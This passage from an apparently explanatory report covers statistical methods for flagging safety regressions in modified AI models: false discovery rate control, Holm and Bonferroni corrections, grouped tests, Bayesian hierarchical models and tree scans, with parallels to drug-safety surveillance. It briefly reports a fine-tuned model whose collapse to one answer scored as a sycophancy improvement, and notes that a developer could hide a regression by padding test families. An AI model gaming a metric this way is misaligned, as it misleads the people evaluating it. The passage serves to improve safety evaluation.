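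Public data are still sparse. The AI Incident Database, which collects mainly news stories, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Divided among, say, 50 AI systems and 20 kinds of harm, they would average 1.2 incidents per pair, too few for most pairs to pass any of the thresholds above. Reports about medical devices that use machine learning may be a better starting point, since regulators already collect them in a standard form. But the study of such reports cited in *From model failure to system harm* covered only 266, of which 16% described actual harm.

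Incident databases also lack a consistent unit to count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase probably comes from a few entries that summarize many conversations, including one that draws on an OpenAI statement about its users. A reporting ratio for self-harm would depend mainly on whether the analyst counted such an entry as one report or as tens of thousands.

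## Controlling the share of false alarms

Comparing harmful response rates directly avoids the distortions of reporting ratios but still produces the false alarms described in the first section. In the invented example, 2,000 one-sided tests at the 5% level produce about 127 flags, about 98 of them false. Statisticians have developed several procedures to limit false flags across a family of tests, which is the set of comparisons for which the tester wants to control an error rate. These procedures do not all control the same error rate.

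### Four error rates

A campaign is one round of testing all 2,000 pairs. It produces R flags, of which V are false.

The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The realised share, or false discovery proportion, is V / R in a single campaign, and counts as zero if the campaign has no flags. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion. The local false discovery rate is the probability that a given pair has not changed, given its p-value.

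| Error rate | What it describes | Value for the uncorrected 5% test (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate | Chance of at least one false flag | Almost 100% |
| False discovery rate | Average share of false flags over many campaigns | About 77% |
| Realised share | Share of false flags in one campaign | Usually 72% to 82%, if the tests are independent |
| Local false discovery rate | Chance that a pair with a given p-value has not changed | 94% at p = 0.05, 37% at p = 0.001 |

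A flag that only just passes has a local rate much higher than the average. A true regression is 3.2 times as likely as an unchanged pair to produce a p-value of exactly 0.05, but unchanged pairs are 49 times as common, so the chance that such a flag is false is 49 / (49 + 3.2), or 94%. In a real campaign, the auditor would have to estimate the ratio of 49 from the data and could never observe the actual share of flags that are false.

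A campaign with no flags counts as zero in the false discovery rate. When no modification has changed anything, a 10% rate therefore allows one campaign in ten to raise flags, even though all of those flags are false. *A direct approach to false discovery rates* (Storey, 2002) argues for averaging only over campaigns with at least one flag. No procedure can keep that version below 10% in every situation, because it equals 100% whenever nothing has changed.

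### Three procedures

The Bonferroni procedure controls the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false flag. With m tests and a target of α, the tester flags every p-value at or below α / m. The family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances of a false flag, which is at most m × α / m = α. This holds however the tests depend on each other.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer pairs:

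1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α / m, the next with α / (m − 1), the next with α / (m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold, and flag all those before it.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with q × k / m.
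3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and flag that pair and every pair with a smaller p-value.

Suppose one modification in the invented example produces the ten p-values below, one for each harm category. All three procedures use a target of 5%, so Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005 for every p-value.

| Rank | p-value (invented) | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Flagged by |
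|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All three |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | Holm, Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | None |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
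| 10 | 0.85 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

The third p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the procedure flags it because the fifth is below its threshold. An uncorrected 5% test would flag the sixth.

Storey explains the Benjamini-Hochberg rule through an estimate of the share of flags that are false. If the tester flags every p-value up to a cutoff t, unchanged pairs will produce at most about m × t flags. Dividing that by R, the actual number of flags, gives the estimate m × t / R. The rule chooses the highest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than q. For the five flags above, the estimate is 10 × 0.024 / 5, or 4.8%.

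The estimate assumes that all m pairs are unchanged, so it is slightly too high. Storey's own method first estimates how many are unchanged, for instance by doubling the number of p-values above 0.5. This allows more flags when many pairs have changed, but it would make almost no difference in the invented example, where 98% are unchanged.

### Correction and power in the invented example

The table shows the results of applying these procedures to the 2,000 pairs in the invented example, 40 of which are true regressions. The calculations use the normal approximation from the first section and assume the tests are independent. Bonferroni's target is 5% and Benjamini-Hochberg's is 10%.

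| Invented example | True regressions found, 500 prompts | False flags, 500 prompts | True regressions found, 2,000 prompts | False flags, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29 | 98 | 40 | 98 |
| Bonferroni | 1.4 | 0.05 | 27 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.3 | 0.5 | 38 | 4 |

With 500 prompts, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05 / 2,000, or 0.000025. A modified model must give about 18 more harmful responses than the original to reach it, while a true regression adds 10 on average. The auditor finds one or two regressions and misses the rest. Holm's procedure gives nearly the same result, because removing one or two tests from 2,000 hardly changes the threshold.

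Benjamini-Hochberg finds four or five regressions. Its cutoff ends up at a p-value of about 0.00024, and fewer than 11% of true regressions have p-values that low. More than half of such campaigns produce no false flags, and most of the others produce one, so the actual share of flags that are false is usually either zero or about 20%.

Correction removes most of the false flags, but it can't detect regressions that are indistinguishable from chance in the available data. To find 38 of the 40 regressions with 500 prompts per category, the auditor would have to flag every pair with a p-value below about 0.27, and about 530 of those flags would be false. With 2,000 prompts per category, Benjamini-Hochberg finds the same 38 with about four false flags, but this requires four million responses from the modified models instead of one million.

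### When every comparison shares one baseline

These calculations treat the 2,000 tests as independent. If the auditor reuses one set of 500 original responses for all 200 comparisons in a category, they are not, and the false flags cluster as described in the first section. When the original answers n₀ prompts and each modification answers n₁, the correlation between the observed differences for two unchanged modifications is

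n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)

which is 0.5 in this case.

Suppose the 40 regressions are spread evenly, so that each category has four regressions and 196 unchanged modifications. If the original gives its expected 5 harmful responses, a modification fails an uncorrected 5% test when it gives 12 or more, and only about one of the 196 will do so by chance. If the original gives 2, a modification fails at 7 or more, and about 47 of the 196 will fail.

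Benjamini-Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate here. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) reviews the proofs, which cover independent tests and tests with a form of positive dependence. Positive dependence roughly means that when one unchanged pair has a low p-value, the others tend to have low ones too, as happens with a shared baseline. But the guarantee applies to the average over many campaigns, and the share of false alarms in a single campaign can be far higher.

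Suppose the auditor treats each category as a separate family and applies Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. In one category, the original model gives only 1 harmful response, while an unchanged modification typically gives about 5. Comparing 5 with 1 gives a p-value of 0.051. About 110 unchanged modifications and all four regressions give 5 or more harmful responses. The threshold for 114 flags is 0.1 × 114 / 200, or 0.057, which is above 0.051, so the procedure flags all 114, and 96% of the flags are false.

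An original model with a true rate of 1% gives at most one harmful response in only 4% of such tests, so the average share of false alarms stays below 10%. With ten categories, however, the chance that at least one is affected is about one in three. Putting all 2,000 pairs into a single family reduces the danger, because one baseline that is low by chance then affects only a tenth of the tests.

The most direct remedy is to run more prompts on the original model alone. With 5,000 per category, as suggested earlier to increase power, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The auditor should also compare the original's count of harmful responses in each category with the median count among the modified models. If the original gave 1 and the median is 5, either the original's count was low by chance or most of the modified models really are worse. Running the original again on new prompts will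 usually show which.

*False Discovery Rate Control Under General Dependence By Symmetrized Data Aggregation* (2020) describes a correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli that works under any dependence between tests. It divides the target rate by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, which is about 8.2 for 2,000 tests. The auditor's 10% target would become 1.2%, and with 500 prompts the procedure would find fewer than one regression on average. The auditor does not need this correction, because a shared baseline creates only positive dependence. The auditor could also limit the probability that the realised share of false alarms exceeds a chosen value, an option Hemerik (2026) covers in *Multiple Testing*. This is stricter than controlling the average share but less strict than Bonferroni.

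Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing*, also aim to control the realised share. They prove that a tester who knew the distribution of the unchanged pairs' test results in that particular campaign could keep the realised share below the target, however the tests depend on one another. A lucky baseline shifts all of these results together, so the shift would be visible in that distribution. Their method estimates the distribution by splitting the data for each test into at least three parts. In simulations where all tests were equally correlated, as they are within one of the auditor's categories, their method remained reliable, while some methods that model dependence explicitly let the realised share exceed its target.

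Their method is a poor match for rare harms, though, because the theory assumes that no two test results are equal. If the auditor split 500 prompts into three parts, a modified model whose rate of harmful responses hadn't changed would give fewer than two harmful responses in each part on average, so many results would be tied.

### Small counts make exact tests cautious

Hemerik defines a valid p-value as one that, when nothing has changed, falls at or below any threshold c with probability at most c. For measurements on a continuous scale, this probability can equal c exactly. Counts of harmful responses are whole numbers, so only certain p-values are possible, and the actual false positive rate of an exact test is often well below the stated rate.

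If the original model's rate of harmful responses is 1% and each model answers 500 prompts, an exact test at the 5% level flags only about 2.3% of modified models whose rate hasn't changed. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags about 0.01% of them. At that rate most models give one harmful response or none, while the test flags a modified model only if it gives at least five, even when the original gives none.

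McNemar's exact test raises fewer false flags but also has less power, and correction makes the loss larger. With Bonferroni's threshold of 0.000025, the test can't flag a pair unless at least 16 labels have changed, even if every change was towards harm. This problem is easy to miss with the normal approximation, which understates p-values for small, very uneven counts. If the auditor in the invented example used an exact test with 500 prompts, Bonferroni would find fewer than one regression on average, and Benjamini-Hochberg would find about half as many as the table shows.

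The auditor can recover some of this power by using the mid-p version of an exact test, described earlier for McNemar's test, which is less cautious. The auditor can also leave out pairs with so few harmful responses in total that no split between the two models could reach the threshold. These pairs can't produce false flags, so they need not count towards the number of tests. Robert Tarone proposed this version of Bonferroni's procedure in 1990. The auditor should report such pairs as untested, since a reader might otherwise assume that they passed.

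### Which tests belong together

The result of a correction also depends on which tests the auditor counts as one family. When the earlier modification's ten p-values were treated as their own family, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% flagged five of them. It would flag none of them among the 2,000 pairs of the full campaign, where the cutoff was about 0.00024 even at 10%.

The better choice depends on how the results will be used. Someone deciding whether to deploy that one modification cares about its ten tests, while a company that screens 200 modifications cares about how many flags its staff must check. But limiting the expected share of false flags to 10% within each modification does not limit it to 10% across all 200. If the auditor treated each modification as a family and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% to each, the procedure would find about 20 of the 40 regressions, assuming that each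 was in a different modification. It would also raise about 25 false flags, more than half of the total. At least 160 families contain no regression, and each of those has a 10% chance of producing false flags.

In a large family of tests, the overall share of false alarms can also be much lower than the share among the tests that matter. Suppose the auditor adds 100 tests of versions whose refusals were deliberately removed. All 100 are obviously worse, and their flags raise the cutoff for every other test from 0.00024 to about 0.006. The procedure now flags 128 pairs, 12 of them falsely, so the overall share is still below 10%. But all 12 false flags are among the 28 for modifications the auditor wanted to test, so 43% of those 28 are false.

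Papers on language models differ in which tests they correct together. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) applies Benjamini-Hochberg separately to each group of simultaneous tests. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, treated all the tests in their paper as one family because they regard the false discovery rate as a property of all the comparisons a paper reports. They fine-tuned small models to stop changing their answers to suit the user's opinion, in 26 training runs, and reported 166 tests. With a target false discovery rate of 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg kept the 77 tests with p-values up to 0.0228. At that rate, about four of the 77 would be expected to be false positives, although the procedure does not identify which.

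All 166 tests in the family used by Mytsyk and colleagues checked only for improvement, so none could flag a safety regression. In one run, the share of answers that changed under user pressure rose by 24 percentage points from 23%. A test for deterioration would have given a p-value below 0.001, but they did not run one. Under a different system prompt, the same run was flagged as a significant improvement because the model had collapsed into giving a single answer to everything, and so never changed its answer under pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues marked this result as misleading. No correction for multiple tests would have caught it, since the improvement in the score was real.

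A family of tests is also hard to interpret if the researcher chooses it after seeing the results. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how quickly a monitor detects a change in the text that a safety classifier receives, pairing each of four classifiers with each of five kinds of change. Leong applied Holm's procedure to eight highlighted comparisons, and seven remained significant.

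Leong reports choosing these eight comparisons only after the main results were available. Holm's guarantee applies to eight comparisons chosen in advance. If a researcher picks the most striking ones, the correction has to cover the whole set they were picked from. Four classifiers and five kinds of change make 20 combinations, and so 190 possible pairwise comparisons. The seven results may well be real, but a correction for eight tests does not show how likely such results were to appear by chance among all 190.

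### Whether to correct safety tests at all

A missed harm can be far worse than a false alarm, which is a serious argument against correcting safety tests for multiplicity. The European drug regulator, then known as EMEA, accepted this argument for the common case in which a clinical trial uses many tests to flag possible risks. It advised in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) that "an adjustment for multiplicity is counterproductive for considerations of safety". EMEA acknowledged that this leaves false positives uncontrolled and told readers to judge each flag by what they already know about the drug. It added that a substantial difference in a serious side effect will raise concern whatever its p-value.

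EMEA made an exception for safety results that a company wants to use in its application for approval or on the drug's label. Those need the same statistical treatment as claims that the drug works. Benda (2017), a statistician at the German drug regulator, still called correcting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when the tests are used as flags, in *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on a planned revision of the guidance. Benda reasoned that regulators want evidence that harm is absent, which a failure to prove harm does not provide.

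Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), however, in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, find no consensus on whether to adjust safety tests for multiple comparisons. They note that ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, describes adjustment as useful even though missed effects are the greater concern.

Correction also gives developers a way to hide a regression. Under Bonferroni's method, a p-value of 0.001 is significant in a family of ten tests but not in a family of 100, so a developer who wanted a modification to pass could add 90 categories of harm in which no one expected a change.

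These are strong arguments against a strict family-wise correction for screening, but they are weaker against a looser error rate. An auditor who is more worried about missed harms can choose a higher false discovery rate. The table shows the consequences in the invented example with 500 prompts. Its last column is based on a simple rule that it is worth checking a flag if

chance that the flag is real × cost of missing a regression > cost of checking the flag

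| Rule (invented example) | True regressions found | False flags | Chance that the weakest flag is real | Cost ratio at which checking it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | 4 | 0.5 | 81% | 1.2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 20% | 8 | 2 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 50% | 18 | 18 | 25% | 4 |
| No correction, 5% test | 29 | 98 | 6% | 16 |

An auditor who uses Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% acts as if missing a regression were only 1.2 times as bad as having to check a flag. That ratio is probably far too low for harms such as help with weapons, so a 10% rate is too strict for deciding what to check further. The uncorrected test makes sense if missing a regression is at least 16 times as bad as having to check a flag.

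An auditor can also weight the tests by severity. In a weighted version of Benjamini-Hochberg, the auditor divides each p-value by a weight fixed in advance, and the weights must average 1. Suppose the most dangerous of the ten categories gets a weight of 5.5 and each of the others gets 0.5. At a 10% rate, the chance of finding a regression in the dangerous category rises from 11% to about 20%, while in the other categories it falls to about 7%. Extra prompts for the dangerous category would help more, but weighting doesn't require any.

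False alarms also waste effort and can make safety worse. If each flag in the invented example took a specialist one day to check, the 127 uncorrected flags would take about six months of working days, most of them spent on modifications that had not changed. *Data Mining in Drug Safety* (Deshpande, Gogolak and Weiss Smith, 2010) describes a continuing debate over automated screening of drug reports, in which one concern is that investigators have to spend resources on alerts that turn out to be clinically unimportant. *Use of the false discovery rate for evaluating clinical safety data* (Mehrotra and Heyse, 2004) warns that too many false positives can needlessly complicate the safety record of a safe drug or vaccine. Similarly, a false alarm might lead a company to reject a harmless modification in favour of one that is worse in some untested way.

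The right error rate therefore depends on what happens after a flag. If the auditor only retests the pair on new prompts, a false flag does little harm and a loose rule is reasonable. If a flag leads directly to a rejection or a published claim that a model is unsafe, the case for correction is much stronger. EMEA similarly distinguishes tests that flag possible risks from tests that support a claim.

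### False discovery rates in drug surveillance

The usual rules for flagging drug reports, such as a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, do not show what share of the flags is likely to be false. In *False Discovery Rate Estimation for Frequentist Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Methods*, Ahmed, Dalmasso and colleagues replaced these fixed thresholds with one based on an estimated false discovery rate. They calculated a one-sided p-value for each drug-event pair, using the reporting odds ratio or an exact test, and estimated the share of false flags at each possible cutoff.

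The standard estimators needed adapting because the tests were one-sided. When an event is reported less often than expected for a drug, the one-sided p-value is close to 1. If many drug-event pairs are like this, the standard estimators overestimate how many pairs are reported at the expected rate, and therefore overestimate the share of false alarms. Model testers would face the same problem if many modifications made a model safer.

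The same research group extended the idea to the gamma-Poisson model described in the previous section. For each pair, the model gives the probability that the underlying reporting ratio is no higher than 1, which is close to a local false discovery rate. The average of this probability over all flagged pairs estimates the share of false flags. With the illustrative prior from that section, the probability is about 31% for the pair with one report where 0.01 were expected, and well below 0.1% for the pair with 20 reports where 5 were expected.

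Simulations support the use of false discovery rates for safety data. *Evaluation of statistical methods for safety signal detection* compared eight methods, including the proportional reporting ratio, the reporting odds ratio and a Bayesian model. Benjamini-Hochberg and a newer double false discovery rate procedure, which uses groups of related events, had the best overall combination of sensitivity and false discovery rate. A likelihood ratio test also did well in large samples. But researchers choose how simulated data are generated, and real reports contain errors that are not due to chance.

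In *Propensity Score-Based Approaches in High Dimension for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, Courtois, Pariente and colleagues (2018) tested 922 drugs for liver injury using 382,484 reports from the French database. They compared the results with a published list of drugs known to cause it and drugs known not to. A simple disproportionality method with a 5% false discovery rate separated the two groups less well than methods that accounted for other drugs in the same report. If patients often take a harmless drug together with a harmful one, both will accumulate reports of injury, and the harmless drug will have a small p-value that is not due to chance.

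When most effects are large, correction may change very little. In *Should methods of correction for multiple comparisons be applied in pharmacovigilance?*, Scotti, Romio and colleagues (2015) examined 29 diabetes drugs and nine outcomes, mainly heart and pancreatic disease, in two databases. Of 311 results with at least one report, 106 were significant without correction, and controlling the false discovery rate removed only one of them. Some associations were already well known and rested on thousands of reports, so their p-values were far below any plausible threshold. The invented example is much less favourable because regressions occur in only 2% of pairs, with about 15 harmful responses in each.

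An association between metformin and heart attacks remained after correction in both databases, even though metformin has an acceptable record for heart safety. Scotti and colleagues suggest that it may come from confounding, which a method designed for random error can't remove. In model testing, a judge that makes different errors on the two models would also cause false flags that remain after correction.

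## Using the fact that harms and modifications come in groups

A modification that makes a model more willing to explain explosives may also make it more willing to explain poisons, and two fine-tunes on the same data may go wrong in the same way. The corrections in the previous section don't use this information, because they treat every pair of modification and harm category as unrelated to the rest.

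Suppose that three of the ten categories in the invented example concern weapons. In each of the three, the original model gives 5 harmful responses to 500 prompts and the modified model gives 10. Each comparison has a one-sided p-value of about 0.10, so a 5% test flags none of them. Pooling the three categories gives 30 harmful responses against 15, each out of 1,500 prompts, with a p-value of 0.012. The three small rises together are therefore stronger evidence than a larger rise from 5 to 12 in a single category, which would have a p-value of 0.043.

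The gain depends on whether regressions cluster. Suppose the 40 regressions in the invented example belong to eight modifications, five each. The auditor adds up each modification's harmful responses over all ten categories and tests the 200 totals, using Bonferroni at 5%. By the normal approximation, this finds about six of the eight modifications, whereas Bonferroni on the 2,000 separate pairs found only one or two regressions. If the 40 regressions belong to 40 different modifications, the test of totals will probably find none. Drug researchers have developed methods that use groups without relying on totals alone.

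### Testing headings first

Drug trials record hundreds of kinds of adverse event, which a standard dictionary groups by body system, such as the heart or the skin. Mehrotra and Heyse proposed the double false discovery rate in 2004 to use this grouping. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, their version needed simulations to control the error rate, and a 2012 refinement removed that need. For a model tester, broad categories of harm such as weapons or online crime take the place of body systems.

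The refined procedure uses adjusted p-values. A test's adjusted p-value is the lowest target rate at which Benjamini-Hochberg would flag it. With a target of q, the steps are:

1. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg within each heading, and note the smallest adjusted p-value.
2. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to these smallest values, one per heading, and keep the headings whose newly adjusted value is at most q.
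3. Pool the original p-values from the headings that remain, apply Benjamini-Hochberg once more, and flag the tests that pass.

The table applies this to one modification at a 5% target.

| Heading (invented example) | p-values of its categories | Flagged by ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg | Flagged by the double procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.004 | All three |
| Personal harm | 0.009, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.009 | None |
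| Online crime | 0.45, 0.6, 0.8 | None | None |

The smallest adjusted p-values within the headings are 0.012 for weapons, 0.036 for personal harm and 0.8 for online crime. The second step raises them to 0.036, 0.054 and 0.8, so only weapons passes. All three weapons categories then pass the last step. The procedure gains two flags in weapons but loses the personal harm category with a p-value of 0.009, because no other category under that heading appears to have worsened.

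*Flagging clinical adverse experiences* (Mehrotra and Adewale, 2012) found in simulations that the refined procedure had a much lower false discovery rate than uncorrected testing, with little loss of power. However, *Identifying signals of potentially harmful medications in pregnancy* (Cavadino, Prieto-Merino and Morris, 2018) points out that the procedure's limit on this rate applies to headings, so the rate among individual flags may exceed it in some situations.

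In *Bayesian hierarchical methods in the detection of potentially teratogenic first-trimester medications* (2020), Cavadino, Prieto-Merino and Morris tried the procedure on a European database, testing 523 medicines against 55 birth defects, with similar medicines grouped together. They checked the results against an Australian government list that rated 44 of the medicines as high-risk in pregnancy. At a target of 50%, the ordinary procedure flagged eight medicines, three of them high-risk, and the double procedure flagged 16, six of them high-risk. At a target of 10%, the double procedure flagged five medicines, four of them high-risk. It therefore found more high-risk medicines than the ordinary procedure did at 50%, with a shorter list, so its advantage did not come only from being less strict. The numbers are small, and the Australian list does not specify which birth defects a medicine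 causes.

Four of the 16 medicines flagged with grouping were insulins, whereas the ordinary procedure flagged one insulin. This is probably confounding by indication, since researchers generally attribute the link between insulin and heart defects to the mother's diabetes. Grouping made this false lead more prominent because all the insulins shared this source of error. Model testers face the same risk if a judge mislabels harmless responses as harmful in several related categories, because the apparent increases in harm would reinforce one another even though they all came from the judge's errors.

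### Letting related harms inform each other

The double procedure makes a yes-or-no decision about each heading. Scott and Donald Berry published a model in 2004 that instead lets the estimates for related events influence one another to varying degrees. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data* identifies their model as the first of several Bayesian methods for analyzing many adverse events together.

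The model works with log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which can take any value, unlike a probability. For a harm category under heading h,

log-odds of the original model's rate = γ

log-odds of the modified model's rate = γ + θ

θ = 0 with probability π_h, and otherwise θ ~ Normal(μ_h, σ_h²)

Here θ is the change caused by the modification. A rise from 1% to 3% corresponds to a θ of about 1.1. The model assigns a separate probability, called a point mass, to θ being exactly zero, so the analyst can calculate the probability that nothing has changed. The first level of the model describes single categories. At the second level, categories under one heading share π_h, μ_h and σ_h, so a rise in one makes a rise in the others more plausible. At the third level, the values of π_h and μ_h for different headings come from common distributions, so headings can also influence each other, but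 more weakly. Software estimates all the levels together, and the analyst flags categories whose probability of a rise exceeds a chosen threshold.

A simplified version can be worked out by hand. Suppose a heading has four categories, the original model's rate is known to be 1%, and each category's rate in the modified model has either stayed at 1% or risen to 3%. On average 2% of categories have risen, as in the invented example, but the share varies greatly between headings. A beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 4.9 describes this share, so most headings have almost no regressions and a few have many. The table gives the probability that the first category has risen, based on 500 prompts in each category.

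| Harmful responses in the first category (invented) | In each of the other three | Probability of a rise, first category alone | Probability of a rise, all four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 34% | 93% |
| 12 | 5 | 34% | 24% |
| 8 | 12 | 0.6% | 13% |
| 15 | 5 | 94% | 90% |

Twelve harmful responses in one category are ambiguous on their own. A regression becomes very likely if the related categories also gave 12, and less likely if they gave 5. With 15 harmful responses, the category's own data are strong enough that the related categories make little difference.

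The point mass is only a convenient approximation for models, since almost any modification changes the weights or the prompt and probably changes some rates slightly. *Two-stage Bayesian hierarchical modeling for blinded and unblinded safety monitoring* (Liu, Wick and colleagues, 2020) omits it and uses a normal distribution for every θ. That version cannot give the probability of no change, but it can give the probability of a rise, which matters more to an auditor.

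For the same medicines and birth defects, Cavadino and colleagues tested related Bayesian models that shrink reporting ratios towards group averages. The version that grouped both medicines and birth defects flagged 71 medicines, including ten of the 44 high-risk ones. The double false discovery rate procedure had flagged only 16, including six high-risk ones. With a stricter threshold, the Bayesian model also flagged 16, but only three were high-risk. The researchers recommended the double procedure, which is also much simpler. Dolk, Damase‐Michel and colleagues (2026), in *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, also prefer it for its simplicity and consider the two approaches to perform similarly.

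### Scanning every branch of a classification

Both methods need the analyst to choose how broad the groups are. The classification of harms forms a tree, with the whole set at the top, headings below it and single categories at the bottom. A modification might do damage at any of these levels, and a tree-based scan statistic tests them all at once.

Suppose that the modified model answers E prompts and the original answers C. For each branch of the tree, let a be the modified model's number of harmful responses and b the original's. The version that Haguinet and colleagues use to compare two groups gives each branch the score

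score = a × ln[(a / (a + b)) / (E / (E + C))] + b × ln[(b / (a + b)) / (C / (E + C))]

This is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better two different rates explain the counts than one shared rate does. The score is zero if the modified model's rate is not the higher one. The adjustment for multiple testing comes from simulation:

1. Calculate the score of every branch.
2. Assign each harmful response at random to one of the two models, in proportion to the number of prompts each answered, and record the highest score anywhere in the tree.
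3. Repeat this thousands of times. A branch's p-value is the share of simulations in which the highest score was at least as high as that branch's.

A heading and its categories overlap, which complicates many multiple-testing corrections. The simulated trees overlap in the same way, so the adjustment accounts for this. Because the method compares scores with the highest score anywhere in each simulated tree, it controls the family-wise error rate for the whole tree.

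Suppose a modification in the invented example gives 13 harmful responses in each of the three weapons categories and 5 in each of the other seven, while the original gives 5 in all ten. Each weapons category scores 1.8. More than 40% of simulations would produce a score that high somewhere by chance alone, so the scan flags no single category. The weapons heading, with 39 harmful responses against 15, scores 5.5, which would happen in only about 1% of simulations. The scan flags the heading but cannot identify which of its categories got worse. With 200 modifications, the auditor could simulate all 200 trees together and record the highest score among them.

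Haguinet and colleagues used data from two large trials of a shingles vaccine to test three kinds of scan that also searched over different periods after vaccination. They counted a flag as correct if the vaccine's official safety information listed the event. After the first dose, the scan that compared vaccinated people with a control group made 38 correct flags, which were 90% of its total. A scan that compared each vaccinated person's early and later periods made 80 correct flags, but these were only 60% of its total. The first scan is closer to a comparison of two models, though the vaccine had many common side effects, so the results may be of little use for judging how well the scan detects rare ones.

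### Grouping the modifications

The auditor can also group modifications by type, by training data, or by original model if there are several. A tree might put all fine-tunes on one branch, those that used a particular dataset on a smaller branch within it, and individual training runs as the leaves. If every run on one dataset is slightly worse, a scan can flag the dataset even when no single run stands out.

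Existing results support some of these groupings more than others. In Kaya's quantization study, different 4-bit methods did not reliably have the same effect on refusals, which is evidence against sharing information among all 4-bit copies of a model. Runs that differ only in random seed have more in common, but even these varied noticeably in the fine-tuning study by Cao and colleagues.

Grouping modifications also makes the original model's sampling error more important. Suppose that 50 fine-tunes on one dataset each answer 500 prompts in a category, and the auditor compares all of them with one set of 500 responses from the original. If each model is expected to give 5 harmful responses, the fine-tunes will typically give about 250 in total, but the original will give 3 or fewer about a quarter of the time. If it gives 3, an auditor who counts its responses 50 times would compare 250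 with 150 and get a p-value below one in a million, even though the fine-tunes are no more harmful than the original.

Counting the original's responses once avoids this mistake, but the comparison still can't be more precise than the estimate of the original's rate. If the auditor runs 500 prompts on the original, an observed rise must be about 0.7 percentage points to be significant in a one-sided 5% test, however many fine-tunes the auditor adds. With 5,000 prompts, a rise of about 0.25 points is enough.

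### Use in drug trials and AI evaluations

Drug researchers have developed many methods of this kind but seem to use them rarely. de Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, found 18 methods in 14 sources. Eleven of the methods were Bayesian and seven controlled an error rate. They saw little evidence that the methods were used in practice, and those published since 2019 had been cited at most six times each. As far as they knew, 12 of the 18 had been evaluated only by their inventors. They suggest that a lack of ready-made software and regulatory guidance may explain the low use.

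AI researchers already use similar statistical models to measure what AI models can do. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its basic equation expresses the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects, such as those of the AI model and the question's subject. The hierarchical version also groups repeated answers by question, questions by subdomain and subdomains by domain, and estimates a success rate, with a measure of uncertainty, at each level.

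The estimates use partial pooling, which is shrinkage towards the group's average. For the auditor's grid, a model in this style might be

log-odds of a harmful response = baseline for the harm category + effect of the modification + effect of that type of modification on that heading + effect specific to the pair

The last three terms together are the estimated regression. If pairs in the data differ mainly because of their type and heading, the model shrinks the last term almost to zero.

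Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for small datasets, including those with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The approach is less helpful for rare harms. If 1% of responses are harmful, 20 prompts produce no harmful response 82% of the time, so the estimate for a pair would depend almost entirely on the rest of its group.

They also argue that a hierarchical model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons, because it estimates everything together. This is reasonable if the model is right. If only pairs with at least a 90% probability of a regression are flagged, at most 10% of the flags should then be false on average. Unlike Bonferroni's guarantee, this limit depends on how well the groups and the assumed distributions fit the data.

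Other AI researchers use hierarchical models for different reasons. *LearnLM* (2024) reports Google's evaluation of a tutoring model, in which participants acted as learners and experts assessed each system several times. The evaluation used hierarchical regressions to avoid counting these repeated judgments as independent evidence. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) analyzes two classifiers' results on many datasets together. Its model gives the probability that the two are practically equivalent, and estimates accuracy with less error than treating each dataset separately. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for evaluations, discusses the Bayesian approach but uses conventional confidence intervals and tests.

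### When only one narrow behaviour gets worse

All these methods gain statistical power by assuming that related harms tend to change together. If a fine-tune damages one behaviour but not related ones, the methods can miss it.

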